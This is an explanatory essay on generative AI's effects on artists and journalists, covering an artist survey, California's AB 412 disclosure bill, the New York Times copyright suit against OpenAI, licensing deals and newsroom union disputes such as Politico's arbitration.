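| Time allowed for tasks | 33% shorter | 65% unchanged |

Sixty-one percent also reported disruption to their employment or business. Some of the written answers resemble the accounts Merchant collected. A graphic designer was surviving on one freelance contract, so specialised that it was hard to replace, and an art director had been fired. But an illustrator who also makes traditional prints said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers.

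The figure on negotiating power matters most for Merchant because it fits his argument about leverage. The survey gives less support to his headline, which describes bosses and clients as embracing AI. Roughly a third of the artists had bosses or clients who encouraged its use, another third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The encouragement came mostly from formal employers. Freelancers' clients often discouraged AI because they worried about copyright, quality or their reputation.

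The survey's sample may also be skewed toward artists who were already angry about AI. Jiang and colleagues found most participants through the first author's social network and told them the study was about AI's impact on the workplace, which they admit could attract people with strong negative views. Ninety-nine percent of participants disliked generative AI. The answers are the artists' own estimates, and nobody checked them against tax returns or invoices.

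Official US data look very different. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Wage data from 2017 to 2024 showed no clear difference in earnings. Census data, which cover freelancers better, showed a modest rise in earnings for the more exposed artists in 2023 that faded somewhat in 2024. Their total hours also rose. Employment in some exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023.

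These results make a general collapse in artists' pay before 2025 unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about illustrators. The exposure scores measure what language models can do, while illustrators compete mainly with image models. The data also end before the image generator used to make the Ghibli pictures came out. An artist who leaves for a job in another field is no longer counted as an artist, so her lost income may not appear in the data.

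Some illustrators are probably losing work and bargaining power, but nobody has yet shown how many are affected or how much they have lost. UNESCO's figures for creators' losses, reported in UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026), are projections, so they don't show this either.

### California's AB 412

Artists can't consent to training, or bargain over it, if they don't know which companies have used their work. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill, AB 412, in February 2025 to address this problem. It would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material they trained on and give copyright holders a way to find out whether their works were included, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Bauer-Kahan told a hearing that the bill did not require developers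 to pay anyone and "doesn't change copyright law at all", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

Supporters filled the Judiciary Committee's hearing room on June 23, 2026 and spilled into the corridor, according to *Standing strong* (2026), a newsletter post by some of them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill from the start. Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, gave EFF's reasons, which Techdirt republished:

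1. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works that a developer could check its data against.
2. An owner can register some works, such as proprietary software, without showing them to the public, so a developer may have nothing to compare.
3. One image on the web may be registered while the next carries a free licence, and often nobody can tell which is which.
4. To the extent that developers did comply, the law would entrench the largest AI companies.

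The first three points are strong arguments against a duty to list every registered work in advance, but much weaker ones against a duty to answer an artist who asks about her own pictures, since she can supply the image and registration number. In 2022 a small company called Spawning built a website where artists could search the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion, and many found their work in it. A developer that keeps its training files could presumably offer a similar search. The worry about large companies is more serious, because Google can afford to keep records more easily than a start-up can.

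BSA, a software industry group, objected that federal copyright law overrides a state law of this kind, and that California should first see how AB 2013 worked. AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires only high-level disclosures about training data, which are unlikely to tell an illustrator whether a company used her pictures.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, the second by 12 votes to none, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on August 13 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

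Labor groups did better in the same session. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills they had championed, on automated decisions and surveillance at work. EFF welcomed both in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026). Like Merchant's argument, these laws deal with employers directly, but they cover how a company manages its workers and would not stop it from replacing an illustrator with an image generator.

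## Journalism: the New York Times case against OpenAI

### Merchant's column on the case

The newspapers suing over AI training employ the people who wrote the work. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, on December 27, 2023. Merchant discussed the suit in his Los Angeles Times column of January 12, 2024, *The AI industry has a battle-tested plan to keep using our content*, eleven days before the Los Angeles Times laid him off. He called the suit "uniquely damning" because the complaint was full of examples of ChatGPT repeating New York Times articles almost word for word.

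Merchant spent most of the column predicting how AI companies would respond. He expected them to say they couldn't afford to pay, claim fair use, dismiss copied output as a rare bug, and lobby. He thought fair use was probably their best argument. He rejected the first argument because Google and Microsoft could obviously afford to pay, and he compared the AI companies to Uber and Spotify, which built their businesses on cutting labor costs. OpenAI had told the House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. Merchant pointed out that this only shows how valuable the material is.

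Merchant's prediction about lobbying has held up fairly well. William Fitzgerald, who used to work on public policy at Google, told him that the companies would recruit outside groups such as the Chamber of Progress to defend fair use. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 court briefs supporting its side, including one that the Chamber of Progress co-wrote (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). But industry recruitment can't explain all of this support, because the list also includes library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defended broad fair use long before ChatGPT.

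The column ends with Fitzgerald urging workers to organize and "fight to get paid fairly for their labor." It doesn't mention that the Times owns most of the articles its reporters write. Since then, Merchant appears to have written more about how newsrooms use AI than about the case.

### What the Times alleges

The complaint said that the companies had relied on millions of copyrighted articles and caused billions of dollars in damages, though it named no sum, as Bergen (2023) reported for Bloomberg. The Times also wanted the court to order the destruction of every model and training set that contains its work, according to *The Gray Lady Takes on the Silicon Bros* (2024). The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a thread discussed in *Copyright Confrontation 1*, counted four kinds of copying in the complaint:

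- OpenAI copied articles into its training data.
- The finished model holds copies of some articles in its parameters.
- ChatGPT gives users articles that the model has memorized.
- ChatGPT fetches articles from the web and gives users their contents.

The last two threaten a newspaper most directly, because a reader who gets the article from a chatbot may not visit the site or subscribe. The complaint also described harm to Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, which earns a commission when readers click its links and buy something. Wirecutter loses that commission when a chatbot repeats its recommendations without the links.

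### Regurgitation as evidence

The Times attached 100 examples of regurgitation to its complaint. In each, the Times gave the opening of an article to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the model produced a continuation that was largely identical to the published text. OpenAI answered in January 2024 that regurgitation was a "rare bug". It suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", as Fortune (2024) reported. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that OpenAI had in effect conceded using the paper's work to build ChatGPT.

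A model can't produce several paragraphs of a Times article word for word by luck, however many attempts the Times needed, so the examples are strong evidence that OpenAI trained on those articles and that the model memorized parts of them. They are much weaker evidence that the Times lost readers, because someone who can type in the opening of an article usually has the article already.

To find out what ordinary users do, the Times asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs. It originally sought 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI then resisted handing over even the 20 million, arguing that it would invade users' privacy and that 99.99% of the conversations (all but 2,000) had nothing to do with the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them with identifying details removed.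 OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied after he ruled.

OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks these lawsuits. The OpenAI expert's count works out to about one case per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI also says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce about 1,200 copied passages a week, far too few to draw many readers away from newspapers.

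The figure may be too low, because it covers only verbatim copying, not close paraphrases, and because OpenAI at some point introduced a filter to block regurgitation. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data and output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the publishers would probably need other evidence of market harm.

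### The fight over fair use

In April 2025 Stein dismissed an unfair competition claim and some claims about the removal of copyright notices, but he let the main copyright claims go ahead. OpenAI says he dismissed more claims in August 2026. In early September all three companies asked him to rule on the main issues without a trial.

OpenAI relies on the two California rulings, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and argues that copyright does not protect reported facts, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The argument about facts helps OpenAI more against a newspaper than it would against a novelist. The Times answers that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and his own appeals court, and that the authors in California never showed that AI output competed with their books. Stein's appeals court ruled against Texaco for photocopying journal articles, so the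 Times is in a better court than it would be in California.

According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also argue that OpenAI had no good reason to use their articles, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news to learn general patterns. This may help the publishers in court, but if a model works as well without news, an AI company has little reason to pay much for news as training data. The argument also weakens Merchant's inference from OpenAI's plea to the House of Lords, because copyrighted work as a whole can be indispensable even if the company could do without any one newspaper, or perhaps all of them.

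News is worth more to a chatbot that answers questions about current events, because it has to fetch today's articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reported that it thinks training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. OpenAI also distinguishes training from browsing, and accuses the publishers of confusing them. Sag, who supports fair use for training, wants the judge to look at what a system produces under realistic conditions, which would make the 24 cases more important than the 100 examples. A ruling that allows training but not reproducing fetched pages seems quite possible, and newspapers could still sell AI companies permission to do the latter.

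The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so even the minimum statutory damages of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles, whether the publishers registered them properly, and whether damages should be calculated per article. Under the statute, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. If Stein treated each daily issue as a compilation, a century of a newspaper would be about 36,500 works and the minimum would fall to about $27 million.

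Stein had not ruled by early November 2026. Axios expects him to decide whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The Times has spent more than $20 million on the suit, according to a WIRED report summarized in AInauten's *Can the New York Times Save Journalism From Our AI Overlords?*.

### Masnick's warning to newspapers

Within days of the suit, Masnick warned in Techdirt's *The NY Times Lawsuit Against OpenAI Would Open Up The NY Times* that a victory would expose the Times to similar suits, since its reporters also learn from other people's work. He also expected any payments to go through a "corruptible collection point" and to entrench a few large companies.

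Newspapers have long borrowed from one another. Jeff Jarvis, then a journalism professor, said in remarks prepared for Congress that they once employed "scissor editors" to copy other papers' articles, CJR reported. Reporters today routinely follow up a rival's scoop, often without paying for it.

The best reply is that reporters who follow up a scoop mostly reuse its facts, which nobody owns. They can read a rival's article, call the same sources and write a new account without copying the original. Stein could rule against OpenAI for copying millions of whole articles, or for reproducing their wording, without making this kind of reporting unlawful. The Texaco ruling made systematic copying of whole articles legally risky in 1994, and newspapers kept following up one another's scoops.

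Masnick's warning applies more strongly to reporters who copy in bulk. An investigative team may scrape thousands of web pages to look for a pattern, and a ruling that treated any mass copying as infringement could put that work at risk. If the Times won such a ruling, some of its own journalism would become harder. Stein can avoid this by distinguishing copying for research from copying to build a product that competes with the source, although OpenAI would say that its training is research too.

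### Who gets the licensing money

The Times would receive the money from a win or settlement, as it does from licensing deals. Axios reported that the Times signed its first AI licensing deal in May 2025, with Amazon. The deal is worth $20 million to $25 million a year, nearly 1% of the paper's 2024 revenue, according to Engadget's *The New York Times and Amazon's AI licensing deal*. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

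No published data show how much of this money reaches American journalists. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI*, calls these "corporate deals" and thinks any reward for journalists is a trickle-down benefit. In France, Le Monde agreed to pass a quarter of such revenue to its journalists. If the Times split a quarter of Amazon's money among 2,000 journalists, each would get about $2,500 to $3,100 a year, which would be a welcome bonus but would not make up for a lost job.

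Freelancers can do better, because they own their articles unless they sign the rights away. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) the Supreme Court ruled that the Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. Publishers responded by demanding broader rights in their contracts, which has left many freelancers with nothing to license.

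Publishers' income can still help their staff indirectly. In *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common* (2026), Matt Pearce argues that the worst problem for media workers is their employers' weakness against much larger technology companies. A paper that loses its readers to chatbots can't pay reporters, however strong their union is. This is probably the best argument that the Times's suit is good for workers, but it depends on what publishers do with the money.

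The newspapers' recent conduct toward their own staff is not very reassuring. The Seattle Times sued OpenAI in September 2026. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reported that its journalists picketed the building on September 30 because the paper would not guarantee that AI wouldn't replace newsroom jobs. The paper had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said this left copy editors and photographers unprotected. At the New York Times, a union of about 700 technology staff says management has refused to explain how it uses AI or plans to use it, according to The Verge's *The AI Fight Brewing Inside the New York Times*.

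### The union victory at Politico

In his newsletter article *The struggle over AI in journalism is escalating*, published on July 18, 2025, Merchant described a widening divide between media executives eager to adopt AI and journalists who have to work with unreliable tools. He discussed union contracts as one remedy, and wrote that the NewsGuild, the largest US union for journalists, counted more than three dozen newsroom contracts with AI provisions. Another remedy he discussed was a New York bill that would make news companies tell workers how they use generative AI and would restrict its use to replace journalists.

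His main example was Politico, whose managers put automatically published AI headlines and snippets at the top of the homepage during the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The headlines and snippets contained obvious errors. Managers later offered paying subscribers AI-generated reports that misrepresented the staff's work. The union contract required 60 days' notice, bargaining over tools that could substantially change jobs, and human oversight. The union filed a grievance and took Politico to arbitration.

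It won, and Merchant reported the ruling in December 2025 in *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*. The arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by failing to provide notice, oversight or a chance to bargain. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed was the goal and accuracy was sacrificed. Press Gazette reported that Politico's managers said they respected the decision. According to the NewsGuild, they later agreed to shut down both tools.

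Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has licensed its journalism to OpenAI since 2023. OpenAI paid the company for its articles under that deal, but the journalists got a say in how their employer used AI through their union contract.

But the contract covers only one employer, excludes most freelancers and does nothing about articles that AI companies have already copied. It requires Politico to bargain over AI but does not forbid the company to replace anyone with it. The union at ABC News later won a stronger promise, that the company will not lay off current employees because of generative AI, according to CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. Even that may be hard to enforce when a company has several reasons to cut jobs. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported that McClatchy, a newspaper chain that is adopting AI content,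 laid off 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters in September 2026. Local papers were losing money and staff long before ChatGPT, so a reporter there would struggle to prove that she lost her job because of AI.
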